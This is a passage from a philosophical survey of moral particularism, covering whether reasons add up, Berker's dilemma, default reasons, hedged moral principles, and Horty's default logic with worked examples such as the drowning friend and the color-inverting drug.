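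*The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing II* describes a pair of cases that supports the opposite conclusion. You are driving two patients to hospital when you see Charlie trapped in the path of a rolling boulder. If you stop to free him, the patients will die, so you may drive on. In the other case, the boulder blocks the road, and you can get through only by pushing it onto Charlie, which you may not do. By Rachels's method, this pair would show that killing *is* worse in itself. Since the method supports both conclusions, we can't rely on it.

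This is better evidence against the method than against adding. Suppose killing someone counts 10 against an act, letting someone die counts 4 against it, and saving two patients counts 7 in favor. Driving past Charlie then totals +3 and is right, while pushing the boulder onto him totals −3 and is wrong. Nothing counts in favor of what Smith and Jones do, so their totals are −10 and −4, and both act wrongly. The difference between killing and letting die is 6 throughout, but it changes the verdict only when something counts in favor of the act. This fits Warren Quinn's view that killing is harder to justify than letting die. That view doesn't imply that an unjustified killing is worse than an unjustified letting die.

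The bathtub cases are a problem for addition only if Smith and Jones behave *equally* badly, and Frances Kamm doubts that they do. She thinks that if killing the wrongdoer would bring the child back to life, it would be permissible to kill Smith but not Jones. It may also be hard to notice any difference between two such horrible acts, which Richard Trammell compares to trying to tell two wines apart after mixing both with green persimmon juice. Kagan is still right that a feature that makes no visible difference in one pair of cases may matter a great deal in another.

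Some moral views conflict with simple addition. Brown (2020), in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, discusses a Kant-inspired view that it is better for virtuous people to be happy than unhappy, but better for vicious people to be unhappy. No fixed value for happiness can produce both results. But Brown argues that Kagan's target is only a naive kind of addition, which counts overlapping parts twice. On a more careful definition, the value of someone's being virtuous and happy is the value of their being virtuous plus the value of their being *happy if virtuous*. If conditional parts like this can have their own values, almost any ranking of whole situations is consistent with some sum.

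Brown's argument is about value, but something similar seems to hold for reasons. If we may give a reason a different weight in each case, we can make the weights add up to almost any verdict. The claim that reasons add up therefore rules out little unless we limit how far their weights can vary.

### Berker's dilemma

Particularists usually hold that both the step from facts to reasons and the step from reasons to verdicts are irregular. Berker quotes Dancy's remark that it is going to be "variability all the way down", and Little reserves the word "particularist" for people who deny that either level can be codified. Berker uses the term *noncombinatorialism* for the view that no finite formula expresses the combinatorial function. He argues that particularists who accept both this view and holism can no longer explain what they mean by a reason.

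He compares reasons with forces. In Newton's physics, the gravitational pull between two particles depends only on their masses and the distance between them, and the total force on a particle is the sum of the separate pulls. In a different world, the pull between two particles might vanish or reverse depending on where all the other particles are, and the pulls might combine differently from one arrangement to the next, with no formula for either. If someone in that world said that one particle was pulling another to the left, it would be unclear what they meant. They couldn't mean that the second particle would move left if the two were alone, that it would move less to the left without the first, or even that the pull makes the total force point more to the left.

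The same three explanations are available for reasons. One is that a reason for an act would settle the matter if nothing else were relevant, which is the isolation test that Dancy rejects. Another is that the act would be less right without the reason. Dancy rejects this too, because removing one feature can change what the others contribute. For example, friendship can be part of the reason it is good to do something for someone, although doing the same thing for a stranger might be even better.

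The remaining explanation is that a reason for an act contributes to making it right. This makes sense only if reasons combine in a suitable way. For example, a reason against an act might have a value of *r*<sub>1</sub> = −3, and a reason for it a value of *r*<sub>2</sub> = 2. Without the first reason, the total in the first three rows below would be 2.

| Rule for the total | Total | Effect of the reason against |
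|---|---|---|
| *r*<sub>1</sub> + *r*<sub>2</sub> | −1 | Lowers the total |
| *r*<sub>1</sub><sup>3</sup> + *r*<sub>2</sub> | −25 | Lowers the total |
| *r*<sub>1</sub><sup>2</sup> + *r*<sub>2</sub> | 11 | Raises the total |
| *r*<sub>1</sub> × *r*<sub>2</sub> | −6 | Depends on the other reason |

Under the squaring rule, the supposed reason against the act helps to make it right. Under the multiplying rule, two reasons against an act make a case for it, since −3 × −2 = 6. Berker calls a function *quasi-additive* if every reason makes a discernible contribution in the direction of its valence, as in the first two rows. His argument then runs roughly as follows:

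1. To call something a reason for an act is to say that it contributes to the act's being right.
2. This makes sense only if the combinatorial function is quasi-additive.
3. If no finite formula expresses the function, particularists have no grounds for thinking that it is quasi-additive.
4. If a finite formula does express it, there are exceptionless principles that lead from reasons to verdicts.
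5. So either particularists cannot say what "counts in favor" means, or there are exceptionless moral principles.

Particularists could avoid this problem by giving up the notion of reasons and saying that the whole situation makes an act right, in a way that nobody can codify. Berker thinks this would suit them better. But they would then lose the argument from holism, because it is about reasons.

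### Knowing the direction without the formula

Step 3 looks like the weakest part of the argument. Berker compares the particularist to someone who says that a certain endless decimal has no finite formula, but also that a 1 never comes directly after a 0 in it. It would be strange to know this about a number picked at random. It is less strange to know that reasons for an act help its case, if this is part of what "for" means. Berker replies that if we can learn one constraint on the function from the meanings of words, we may be able to learn enough others to give us a formula. That may be so, but this constraint alone is far from enough. There are infinitely many more quasi-additive functions than finite formulas, so most of these functions have no formula.

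Lechler (2012), in *Do Particularists Have a Coherent Notion of a Reason for Action?*, imagines that we add up the reasons in some cases, but in others we first double the weight of every reason against the act, and no finite rule specifies which cases are which. In both kinds of case, reasons for the act still count in its favor and reasons against it still count against it. Berker had warned that joining two well-behaved rules can produce a badly behaved one. For example, if we normally add but subtract an extra 500 whenever *r*<sub>1</sub> is exactly 10, then a reason in favor with a weight of 10 lowers the total by 490. Lechler answers that the doubling rule has no such penalty.

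Her example needs one restriction, which is that strengthening a reason in favor must not trigger the doubling. Otherwise, strengthening a reason in favor from 4 to 5 could double an opposing reason of 3 and turn a total of +1 into −1. With this restriction, the doubling can begin only when the reasons against get stronger or the reasons in favor get weaker, which still leaves infinitely many places to put the boundary.

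Lechler also denies that particularists must know that the function is quasi-additive. It may be enough that their view is consistent with this and that reasons have behaved this way in every case they have considered. The appeal to past cases is less convincing, because we must already know a reason's valence to check whether it contributed in that direction. The appeal helps someone who already understands what reasons are, but Berker was asking what that understanding consists in.

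Dancy seems to reject quasi-additivity. He compares reasons to rats, because two that are supposed to be on the same side may turn and fight each other. Lechler illustrates this with a choice between two bars. One has live music, which you like, but the musicians are bad. You then learn that they play folk music, which you don't much like, but you mind bad playing less in folk music. With invented weights, the live music counts 3 in favor of going and the bad playing 8 against, for a total of −5. The folk music counts 2 against, but it also reduces the weight of the bad playing to 3, so adding this reason against going raises the total to −2.

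Lechler explains that the folk music contributes directly as a reason against going and indirectly by weakening another reason. Only its direct contribution has to match its valence, and it does. That seems right, but it means that Dancy's rats are no evidence for noncombinatorialism, because once the weights are fixed, the total is simply 3 − 3 − 2.

Lechler adds that Dancy thinks people revise their view of the whole situation with each new consideration, and that the weights change as they do so. They don't find all the weights first and then combine them. This may well be how people deliberate, but Berker also asks what makes the act right given all the facts, and the order in which someone noticed those facts doesn't affect that.

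### Taking "counts in favor" as basic

T. M. Scanlon holds that any attempt to explain what a reason is leads back to the same idea, a consideration that counts in favor of something. A particularist could likewise refuse to define "counts in favor". Berker replies that an undefined notion still has to make sense. If facts that "favored" acts were as likely to make them wrong as right, nobody would know what the word meant. He is right that even an undefined notion of favoring needs some connection with verdicts, but that connection need not be a finite rule. For example, if Maya breaks a promise to her brother because other reasons outweigh it, she can still owe him an apology. This further verdict helps to show what it means for the promise to count even when she rightly breaks it.

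Particularists could instead accept a formula for combining reasons and confine all the irregularity to how facts give rise to reasons. Berker doubts that many would, because they would then have to argue about maximizing and satisficing, which is the kind of theorizing they distrust. But they would concede less than step 5 suggests. "Do the act with the greatest balance of reasons in its favor" may have no exceptions, but nobody can learn from it whether a promise to a drunk man is a reason at all. Cullity and Tucker go further toward generalism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they argue that holism is compatible with the commonsense features of reasons that critics such as Berker and Gert appeal to, though the kinds of holism they have in mind reject particularism.

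Berker's argument therefore doesn't show that holism and noncombinatorialism together make talk of reasons incoherent, but it does show that particularists cannot deny all structure at the second step. They have to accept that a reason for an act generally makes the verdict more favorable to that act, and a reason against it less favorable. To deny that there is any further structure, they need a better argument than a general suspicion of formulas.

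Ross has an easier time with valence. Since he thinks promises always count in favor of keeping them, he can explain what this means by pointing to cases in which nothing else matters. But he also held that no general rules determine which duties are more stringent. His followers have a motive for agreeing, because a list of duties with a complete set of rules for weighing them would amount to a single master principle. This leaves them with a version of Berker's problem about weight. A case in which only Maya's promise matters may show that it counts in favor of handing over the keys, but not how much. A Rossian may then say that the danger outweighs the promise. But if the Rossian can say nothing about their weights except that Maya ought to keep the keys, the weights do not explain the verdict.

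## Default reasons and hedged principles

Particularists often hold that almost anything, even the color of someone's shoelaces, could be a moral reason in the right context. McKeever and Ridge object that this view flattens the moral landscape. On this view, pain and shoelace color can each count for an act, against it or not at all, so the two seem to have equal standing. But hurting people plainly matters in a way that shoelaces do not. Some particularists share this worry. Mark Lance and Little point out that, if holism is all there is to say, lying has no closer connection with wrongness than telling the truth does.

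Utilitarians and Kantians can agree that shoelace color might matter indirectly. If Maya promises to wear red laces to a parade, for example, their color matters because of the promise. To disagree with these theories, particularists must mean that the color could itself be a reason. McKeever and Ridge complain that nobody has given a credible example of this, and doubt that one exists.

### Reasons that arrive switched on

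Dancy answers that some considerations are default reasons, which are reasons unless something prevents them from being so. In his metaphor, they "arrive switched on, though they may be switched off" by the circumstances, while other considerations arrive switched off. The difference lies in what needs explaining. If a remark would hurt someone, we need an explanation only if the pain doesn't count against making it. If shoelace color counted against a remark, we would want to know what made it count, so shoelace color needs an enabler, which pain does not.

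A consideration can be a default reason in only one direction. Lance and Little think that pain can count in favor of an activity when it is part of an athletic achievement, but that the achievement must then explain why. Dancy thinks that when pain counts against an act, it does so because of what pain is. He isn't making a claim about how often this happens.

McKeever and Ridge first object that every reason needs at least one enabler, because ability is a global enabler. Dancy can avoid this by saying that a default reason needs no *local* enabler. Their main objection is harder to avoid. It relies on their view that enablers and disablers are two descriptions of the same thing. Suppose that pain always counts against an act unless the pain is part of some excellence or part of a deserved punishment. Then the fact that it is part of neither is an enabler. The only reasons that need no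 local enabler are therefore invariant reasons, which nothing can disable. Dancy's distinction then no longer does what he wanted, which was to single out some of the *variable* reasons as special.

Dancy could reply that the absence of a disabler explains something only to a person who might have expected one. That is plausible, but it makes a default reason depend on what people expect rather than on the nature of pain.

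McKeever and Ridge are content with a distinction of that sort. When people explain something, they leave out what everyone already knows. Almost everyone knows that causing pain is usually a reason against an act, so "it would hurt her" normally needs no further comment. Adapting an example from Hart, McKeever and Ridge imagine rational, crab-like creatures with shells so tough that most of their pain comes from athletic effort. If these creatures agreed that such pain counts in favor of the effort, they probably wouldn't regard pain as a default reason against anything. This version distinguishes pain from shoelace color in our world, but shoelace color would also be a default reason in a world where it usually counted against an act and everyone knew it. McKeever and Ridge think the mistake was to allow that shoelace color could ever be a reason.

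### Presumptive reasons and what is normal

Cullity gives a fuller account of what makes some considerations special. He calls a consideration a *presumptive reason* if it is a *pro tanto* reason unless something undermines it. His list includes the facts that I would enjoy something, that someone needs it, that others are relying on me, that I promised, that an act would force someone against their will, and that it would be a lie. Each of these is connected with a good person's character, and many are central to a particular virtue. Kindness, for example, requires treating someone's need as a reason unless something undermines it. No virtue consists in responding to shoelace color, so on this account pain and shoelace color differ in more than how often they count as reasons.

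The same list also explains the exceptions. Cullity thinks that an enjoyment, need or promise has bad content, and so gives no reason, if it goes against another norm that a good person would recognize. Enjoying power over others goes against the norm about forcing people, so this enjoyment is no reason to seek power. But these norms have exceptions too. The murderer's plan goes against the norm about harming people, but stopping him by force goes against the norm about forcing people. We need to explain why his plan undermines our reason not to force him, and not the other way round. It may be enough that we would use force only because of his plan, but this doesn't follow from the list alone.

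Cullity also relies on what people normally expect when he leaves the absence of disablers out of a reason. Väyrynen (2004), in *Particularism and Default Reasons*, argues that this commits him to the claim that default reasons are *normally* reasons, which depends too much on what the world happens to be like. Väyrynen gives the example of a "Nasty World" whose inhabitants are deceitful and sadistic. Most of them promise only because someone has manipulated them, so a promise there normally gives no reason to keep it. But it would be odd if this changed the moral nature of promising. Tuck (2025), in *Moral Particularism and the Non-Flatness Requirement*, discusses the example at length and adds that if defaults depended on statistics, a change from 51% to 49% could turn "lying is usually wrong" into "lying is usually right."

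Väyrynen concludes that calling something a default reason implies nothing definite about how often it counts. He also thinks default reasons give particularism no special support, because generalists can equally well distinguish a reason from the conditions that allow it to be one.

### Doing without default reasons

Some particularists see no need to distinguish pain from shoelace color in this way. Alan Thomas accepts that the moral landscape is flat and denies that this is an objection. Hicks (2014), in *Particularism Doesn't Flatten*, replies instead that particularists never had to claim that anything can be a reason. According to her *minimal particularism*, no finite description of a situation guarantees a verdict or the direction in which a feature counts. Infinitely many facts may therefore affect whether a lie counts against an act. But an infinite list can leave things out, as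 the list of even numbers leaves out 7. A minimal particularist can therefore agree with utilitarians that shoelace color never matters directly and still disagree with them about whether pain always counts.

This answers the objection about shoelaces, but leaves one about pain and pleasure. If both can count for or against an action, there seems to be no deep difference between them. Hicks accepts this as part of particularism, but adds that pain and pleasure still play very different roles in people's lives. Her point is close to McKeever and Ridge's distinction based on common knowledge, and the crab-like creatures raise the same problem for it.

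Tuck rejects default reasons and thinks nobody could answer the flattening objection in its own terms. To know which considerations are central to morality everywhere, we would have to know every situation people could ever face, including new ones like those that nuclear weapons created. But Tuck thinks we don't need this knowledge to decide what to do. We need to know only the "local shape" of our own situation, meaning the reasons present and their relative weights.

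Tuck's standard for knowledge seems too high. We know that twice any whole number is even without checking every case, because we understand why it must be. Someone who understands what pain is might similarly know that it matters more than shoelace color. The local picture also leaves out what people bring to new situations. A doctor who arrives at an accident looks for people in pain and ignores their shoelaces before she knows much else about what happened.

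### Principles with exceptions

A default reason can easily be restated as a principle. If lying is a default reason against an act, then "lying is wrong, unless something prevents it from being wrong" looks true. But "telling the truth is wrong, unless something prevents it from being wrong" may look just as true, because something usually does prevent it. A principle with unspecified exceptions might therefore mean only that lying is wrong except when it isn't. To avoid being empty, a hedged principle has to rule something out. One test is whether the principle becomes false when we replace "lying" with "telling the truth".

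Holton, Lance and Little, Väyrynen, Luke Robinson and Ravi Thakral each have an account of moral principles that allows "lying is wrong" to be true even though some lies are permissible.

| Account | What "lying is wrong" means |
|---|---|
| Holton | A lie is wrong if no other true principle supersedes this one in the case at hand. |
| Lance and Little | Lying is wrong in privileged conditions, and we understand other cases as departures from them. |
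| Väyrynen | A lie is wrong if the ground that explains why lying is wrong applies to it. |
| Robinson | Lying is disposed to make an act wrong, even when something stops it from doing so. |
| Thakral | Lying is wrong in the way that tigers have stripes. |

We can compare the accounts by applying them to two lies. In the first, a murderer asks where his victim is hiding, and you send him the wrong way. In the second, you deceive an opponent in Diplomacy, a board game in which players make secret alliances and often break them.

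### "That's it"

Holton starts from a problem about logic. If some premises entail a conclusion, adding another premise can't stop them from entailing it. But moral arguments seem to break down when we add further facts. "This is a lie, and you shouldn't lie, so you shouldn't do this" sounds fine until we learn that the lie would save a life. His solution is to add a clause to the principle and a matching premise. He uses killing as his example, but an argument about lying would run:

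1. This is a lie.
2. If something is a lie, and that's it, you shouldn't do it.
3. That's it.
4. So you shouldn't do this.

"That's it" means that no other true principle supersedes this one, given the facts. One principle supersedes another if it applies to a more specific kind of case and gives an incompatible verdict. At the murderer's door, the superseding principle might be that you may tell a lie to save an innocent person from murder, if that's it. Line 3 is then false, so the argument is valid but unsound. In Diplomacy, the superseding principle might concern lies that all the players have agreed to allow. Holton's account treats the two lies alike because it concerns only verdicts. It leaves open whether deceiving the murderer still counts slightly against the act while deceiving an opponent does not count against it at all.

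Holton denies that the "that's it" clause assumes the argument's conclusion. People who reject a moral argument often do so because they think it ignores something relevant, so "that's it" is a substantial claim that they can dispute. He also points out that utilitarians need a similar premise, because a list of the pleasures and pains an act would cause settles whether the act is right only if the list is complete.

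Timothy Williamson raised the more technical worry that every principle might turn out to be true. Take the absurd principle "if something is a lie, and that's it, you should do it". To refute it, we need a lie that you shouldn't tell and for which "that's it" is true. But the principle "if something is a lie and grass is green, and that's it, you shouldn't do it" is more specific and gives the opposite verdict, so it supersedes the absurd principle in every case we might offer as a counterexample. "That's it" is then false in those cases, and we can't refute the absurd principle. Holton replies that genuine moral principles contain no idle conditions such as "grass is green". He hasn't worked out the details, but the restriction is reasonable, since the color of grass has nothing to do with why lying is wrong.

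With this restriction, the principle about lying passes the test. "If something is telling the truth, and that's it, you shouldn't do it" is false, because when you tell a stranger the time, nothing supersedes it, yet you do nothing wrong. The principle about lying doesn't specify which other principles might supersede it. Holton accepts that we can never be certain that "that's it" is true. He counts his view as particularist because no finite set of these principles yields every moral verdict. Väyrynen's 2011 survey lists him among philosophers sympathetic to particularism.

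### Privileged conditions

Lance and Little hold that privileged conditions need not be common. They observe that fish eggs normally turn into fish, although the vast majority never do. Conditions are privileged because we understand other cases by reference to them. Five-a-side football, for example, counts as football because of its relation to the eleven-a-side game.

Lance and Little's own example of an exception is the game Diplomacy. To understand why lying doesn't count against an act there, we have to see the players as having agreed to the game in a context where lying usually does. But we can understand what is wrong with an ordinary lie without having heard of Diplomacy. The case of the murderer at the door may be another kind of exception. Lance and Little also say that killing counts against an act unless things are morally amiss, and things are certainly amiss in that case.

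Their principle also passes the test. We can understand why it's fine to tell someone the time without first thinking about betraying a murderer's intended victim, so we don't understand harmless truths as departures from cases in which telling the truth is wrong.

McKeever and Ridge argue that the idea of privileged conditions does little by itself to distinguish default reasons from other reasons. Every reason supports a reliable inference in some circumstances, namely those in which all its enablers are present and nothing disables it. Even shoelace color would, if it could be a reason. Lance and Little therefore need the asymmetry in understanding, but McKeever and Ridge think it may be too easily satisfied, because to understand why anything is not a reason in one case, we generally need some idea of how it could be a reason in another.

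They suggest limiting the asymmetry to considerations that can reverse direction. This works for pain if criminals deserve to suffer. Someone who believes this has to understand that pain is normally something to avoid, but people can understand that without believing in retribution. It doesn't work for lying, because the fact that a move in the game Diplomacy involves a lie is not a reason to make it. The player lies because it may help her win. So the narrower asymmetry leaves out lying, which is surely one of the central moral considerations.

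Lance and Little could reply that the example of Diplomacy shows more than the trivial point that exceptions contrast with rules, because the players' agreement makes sense as a release from a norm that would otherwise apply to them. That seems right about games, but the murderer has not agreed to anything, so the reply doesn't extend to that case.

It is hard to say whether Lance and Little are particularists or generalists. Väyrynen's survey names them, along with Dancy, as the most prominent particularists. But according to McKeever and Ridge, Lance and Little think particularism doesn't challenge moral laws at all and only requires us to reconsider what those laws look like. Vojko Strahovnik, whose work Tuck discusses, concludes that their view is not particularist, because it needs general principles as its basis.

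### Grounds and dispositions

Väyrynen calls himself a generalist. In *A Theory of Hedged Moral Principles* (2009), he connects each principle with a *normative basis*. For the principle against lying, this basis explains both why lying is wrong when it is and why some lies aren't wrong. Suppose the basis is the one Cullity gives, respect for people's pursuit of their own ends. Diplomacy players want a game in which anyone may deceive anyone, so deceiving them doesn't interfere with what they are trying to do. The murderer's end doesn't deserve respect, so lying to him isn't wrong either.

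Suppose instead that lying is wrong because it manipulates people's beliefs without their consent. Deceiving a Diplomacy player is still harmless, but there is now a reason not to deceive the murderer, though the victim's life outweighs it. People who accept the same hedged principle can therefore disagree about its exceptions if they disagree about its basis.

Väyrynen's account is probably the strongest reply to the charge that hedged principles are empty. The principle against lying is false if no single ground explains why lies are wrong, and "telling the truth is wrong" is false unless something about truth-telling as such makes it wrong. The principle against lying can also remain true in the Nasty World, though it may rarely apply there. But a particularist can ask whether the ground's relevance varies from case to case. If respect for people's ends sometimes fails to matter, Väyrynen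 needs a further ground to explain why. He must eventually find a ground that needs no such explanation, or accept that the explanations never end.

In *Moral Principles as Moral Dispositions* (2011), Robinson, also a generalist, argues that moral principles are real dispositions that belong to individual people and explain what they are obliged to do. A fragile glass is disposed to break when dropped, even if bubble wrap keeps it from ever breaking. Similarly, lying could be disposed to make an act wrong without making every lie wrong. In Diplomacy, the players' agreement would work like the bubble wrap. At the murderer's door, we could say either that the murderer's purpose prevents the disposition from having its effect, or that the disposition has its usual effect but a stronger one opposes it.

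The advantage of this account is that the principle needs no exceptions, just as "glass is fragile" needs no empty clause excepting the cases where glass doesn't break. But a claim about dispositions can also be empty, as when the doctor in Molière's play explains that opium makes people sleep because it has a power to make people sleep. A claim about fragility is informative because we know roughly what makes glass break and what protects it. Robinson needs a similar explanation for lying, and if he bases it on what is wrong with deceiving people, his account will resemble Väyrynen's.

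### Lies and tigers

"Tigers are striped" is a generic, a generalization about a kind that can be true even if some members of the kind are different. A generic doesn't indicate how many exceptions there are. "Ducks lay eggs" is true although only adult females do, and "Ticks carry Lyme disease" is true although only about 1% of them do. But people reject "Books are paperbacks", even though most books are. Tuck describes how Thakral (2023) uses generics to explain moral principles. This helps with the Nasty World, because a generic about promises could stay true even where most promises fail to bind anyone.

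Generics have content, because some of them are false, presumably including "telling the truth is wrong". The cases of the murderer and the Diplomacy player don't refute "lying is wrong", just as a white tiger without stripes doesn't refute "tigers are striped". But the generic alone doesn't explain why these two lies are exceptions, or settle how much to infer about a new case. As Väyrynen explains, it is reasonable to infer from "birds fly" that Tweety, a bird, can fly, and then to withdraw the conclusion on learning that Tweety is a penguin. John Horty has developed a formal logic for this kind of reasoning. But it seems much less reasonable to infer from "ticks carry Lyme disease" that a particular tick carries it, since it almost certainly doesn't. If "lying is wrong" were like the generic about ticks, it could be true even if 99% of lies were harmless.

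Tuck makes a related objection. Insisting that every tiger has stripes does little harm, but someone who insists that every lie is wrong may tell the Nazis where their neighbors are hiding. In morality, people care whether a claim is true in the case before them. This is a good reason not to treat moral generics as exceptionless, but Thakral doesn't recommend treating them that way. The more serious problem is that a generic can be true for many reasons, and only some of those reasons would make it a reliable sign that a particular lie is wrong.

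Tuck presents the account as a way of developing particularism. It is at least compatible with particularism, since nobody can work out from a generic alone whether a given lie is wrong. But generalists can welcome it too, because it allows "lying is wrong" to be a true principle rather than just a rule of thumb.

### What is left to disagree about

Particularists, as Hicks defines them, could accept all of these accounts. Her definition rules out finite principles on which a purely descriptive feature guarantees a verdict or always counts in the same direction. Holton's clause refers to other moral principles, and Väyrynen's refers to a moral ground, so neither is purely descriptive. Dispositional and generic principles don't guarantee anything about a particular lie.

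If the hedge is generous enough, even a utilitarian could count as a particularist. McKeever and Ridge imagine one who admits that the right act doesn't always produce the most pleasure, but insists that the exceptions are too remote to matter to moral philosophy. Most particularists want to reject utilitarianism, so they have to find exceptions in ordinary life.

Dancy's cautious formula divides particularists from generalists differently, since it denies that moral thought depends on principles. But Little writes that "mastery of moral concepts is mastery of defeasible generalizations". If so, nobody could fully understand wrongness without grasping some principle such as "in suitable conditions, lying is wrong". Dancy disagrees. He says we can understand a case in which cruelty doesn't count against an act without knowing any rule about cruelty. On this question, Little is closer to many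 generalists than to Dancy.

The clearest remaining disagreement is whether the exceptions to a principle have a common source. Respect for people's ends may explain why you can lie both to the murderer and in Diplomacy. Väyrynen expects some such ground to explain the other exceptions too, including those nobody has thought of yet. Dancy can accept the explanation of these two cases and still expect the next exception to need a different explanation.

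## Default logic as a model of moral reasons

Accounts of hedged principles focus more on what a single principle means than on how to reason when several apply to the same case and some have exceptions. The philosopher and logician John Horty has worked out a precise account of such reasoning, and he uses it to argue that holism about reasons is compatible with general rules.

Holton's puzzle about moral arguments arises because ordinary deductive logic is monotonic, which means that adding a premise never removes a conclusion. In an example from Nair and Horty's *The Logic of Reasons* (2014), you have promised to meet Emma for lunch, and on the way you find your friend Max drowning in a canal. If the principle "keep your promises" entails that you ought to meet Emma, and another principle entails that you ought to rescue Max, then you ought to do two things that you can't do together. Knoks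 points out in *Moral Principles*, about a similar case, that standard logics of "ought" then let us infer that you ought to do anything whatsoever.

In a nonmonotonic logic, new information can remove a conclusion. Raymond Reiter introduced one such system, default logic, in 1980, and it became widely used in artificial intelligence. Horty adapted it into a theory of reasons in a paper, *Reasons as Defaults* (2007), and a book of the same title (2012).

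### Facts, defaults and priorities

Horty's system starts with a set *W* of background facts, a set *D* of default rules, and a priority ordering on those rules. Each default rule leads from a premise to a conclusion unless something interferes. In the ordering, *d* < *d′* means that *d′* has a higher priority than *d*, and some pairs of rules may have no ranking. Default rules differ from Dancy's default reasons, which are considerations that need nothing to switch them on.

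A scenario is a set of defaults that someone might accept. We test a scenario *S* by assuming the facts and the conclusions of the defaults in *S*, then checking each default against them. In the formulas below, ⊢ means "entails" and ¬ means "not".

| A default *d* is | if | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| triggered | its premise follows | *W* ∪ Conclusion(*S*) ⊢ Premise(*d*) |
| conflicted | the opposite of its conclusion follows | *W* ∪ Conclusion(*S*) ⊢ ¬Conclusion(*d*) |
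| defeated | a triggered default with a higher priority rules out its conclusion | for some triggered *d′* > *d*, *W* ∪ {Conclusion(*d′*)} ⊢ ¬Conclusion(*d*) |
| binding | it is triggered, and neither conflicted nor defeated | |

A scenario is stable if it contains exactly the defaults that are binding in it. Someone who accepts a stable scenario has no grounds for dropping or adding anything. Horty also requires that we can build the scenario up in steps from the facts. Otherwise the default "if you are going, go" could support itself, because accepting its conclusion would supply its premise. He calls a scenario that meets both requirements "proper". *Moral particularism in the light of deontic logic* (Parent 2011) sets out a more complicated definition of defeat from Horty's later work, which allows several defaults to defeat another one together, but the simple version is enough for the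 examples here.

When a default is triggered, its premise is a reason for its conclusion. What you ought to do depends on the defaults in a proper scenario, which may not include every triggered default, so a reason can exist without prevailing.

### Lunch with Emma

The facts are that you promised to meet Emma, that Max is drowning, and that you can't both meet her and rescue him. There are two defaults:

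- **Meet:** if you promised to meet Emma, meet her.
- **Rescue:** if Max is drowning, rescue him.

Rescue has the higher priority. There are four possible scenarios:

| Accepted | Triggered | Conflicted | Defeated | Binding | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Both | Neither | Meet | Rescue | No |
| Meet | Both | Rescue | Meet | Neither | No |
| Rescue | Both | Meet | Meet | Rescue | Yes |
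| Both | Both | Both | Meet | Neither | No |

The only stable scenario contains just Rescue, so you ought to rescue Max. Meet is still triggered, so your promise is still a reason to meet Emma, and this may be why you owe her an explanation. If Max were not drowning, Rescue would not be triggered, and you ought to meet her.

Without a ranking, accepting only Meet and accepting only Rescue would both be stable. That would be the wrong result here, but it suits another of Nair and Horty's examples, in which you have accidentally promised to have dinner alone with each of two identical twins on the same evening. We can then conclude either that you ought to keep each promise, though you can't keep both, or only that you ought to keep one or the other. Horty develops a logic for each answer. In Knoks's system, equally strong principles cancel each other, so you have no obligation to dine with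 either twin. That seems wrong, because staying at home would break both promises.

### The color drug

The drug that makes red things look blue and blue things look red requires something besides ranking. Dancy thinks that the red appearance no longer supports "it's red" at all, whereas a defeated default still supplies a reason. Horty's solution is to let defaults have conclusions about other defaults. In particular, a default can conclude that another one is "out", and a default that is out cannot be triggered even if its premise is true. The facts are that the thing looks red, that you have taken the drug, and that nothing is both red and blue all over. We can use three defaults:

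- **Red:** if it looks red, it is red.
- **Blue:** if it looks red and you have taken the drug, it is blue.
- **Exclude:** if you have taken the drug, Red is out.

The reasoning then goes as follows:

1. The facts include the premise of Exclude, and nothing opposes its conclusion, so every stable scenario contains it.
2. Exclude takes Red out of play, so the appearance is not a reason to believe that the thing is red.
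3. The facts also include the premise of Blue, and with Red out of play nothing opposes its conclusion.
4. The only stable scenario therefore contains Blue and Exclude, and you should conclude that the thing is blue.

If you haven't taken the drug, only Red is triggered, so you should conclude that the thing is red. The three rules are the same in both cases, and only the facts differ.

We could get the same conclusions by dropping Exclude and ranking Blue above Red. But then the red appearance would still be a reason to believe that the thing is red, though a defeated one. The logic can express both Dancy's description of the case and an atomist's, but it doesn't determine which is correct.

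Even with Exclude, Dancy might object to Blue, because its premise combines the appearance with the drug. He holds that the appearance alone is the reason to believe that the thing is blue, and that the drug only enables it to be a reason. We can represent this with exclusion too. We replace Blue with the simpler default "if it looks red, it is blue", add a second default that normally excludes it, and add a third that excludes the second when you have taken the drug. The appearance is then the whole reason, and the drug is an enabler. This is more cumbersome, but it shows that enablers need not be parts of reasons in default logic.

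Exclusion also applies to reasons for action. Raz gives the example of Colin, who is deciding whether to send his son to a private school. Colin has promised his wife that he will consider only their son's interests in decisions about the boy's education. The promise excludes other reasons, such as Colin's worry that the choice would undermine his support for public education, but it isn't itself a reason for or against the school. Nair and Horty treat this the same way as learning that a witness is unreliable, which removes the witness's statement from consideration without supporting the opposite.

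Some sets of defaults have no stable scenario. Suppose Eric tells you that he is unreliable. If you believe him, you should disregard what he said, but then you lose your reason to disregard it. Horty's theory gives no answer in this case, though an earlier theory by the philosopher John Pollock does.

### Reasoning about priorities

In the example of Max, we stipulated that Rescue has the higher priority. Horty also allows defaults to have conclusions about priority. Each scenario then has its own ordering, made up of the rankings that follow from the facts and the scenario's conclusions, and the scenario must be stable under that ordering. The definition only requires the rankings and the other conclusions to fit together, so it is not circular.

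This lets us represent Dancy's intensifiers and attenuators. Suppose Maya's brother is sober, she has promised to lend him her car, and she now wants it for a trip of her own. One default favors lending the car because she promised, and another favors keeping it because of the trip. We can add two more:

- If nobody else could lend him a car, the promise has priority over the trip.
- If his neighbor would gladly lend him one, the trip has priority over the promise.

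Neither of these favors lending or keeping the car. If nobody else could lend him a car, the only stable scenario is one in which Maya lends hers. If the neighbor would lend him one, the only stable scenario is one in which she keeps hers. The neighbor's offer thus weakens the promise as a reason without being a separate reason to take a trip, as Dancy thinks an attenuator should.

However, an ordering shows only which of two reasons is stronger. If Maya's promise outranked her trip, learning that nobody else could lend a car would change nothing in the model, although it would surely make the promise weightier. This becomes a problem when reasons add up. Nair and Horty describe a man invited to an inconvenient wedding. He would like to see his aunts Olive and Petunia, who will both be there. The inconvenience outweighs seeing either aunt alone, but not seeing both. If the model contains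 one default for the inconvenience and one for each aunt, the inconvenience is the strongest default, so he stays at home.

We can add a fourth default for seeing both aunts and rank it highest, but its rank is unrelated to the ranks of the defaults for each aunt. We also can't assume that two reasons for the same thing are always stronger together. Two symptoms might each be a reason to give a patient a certain drug, but together suggest a different disease, for which the drug is unsuitable. In 2014 Nair and Horty knew of no successful account of which reasons combine and how strong the combination is. Default logic therefore explains how reasons defeat one another better than it explains how they add up.

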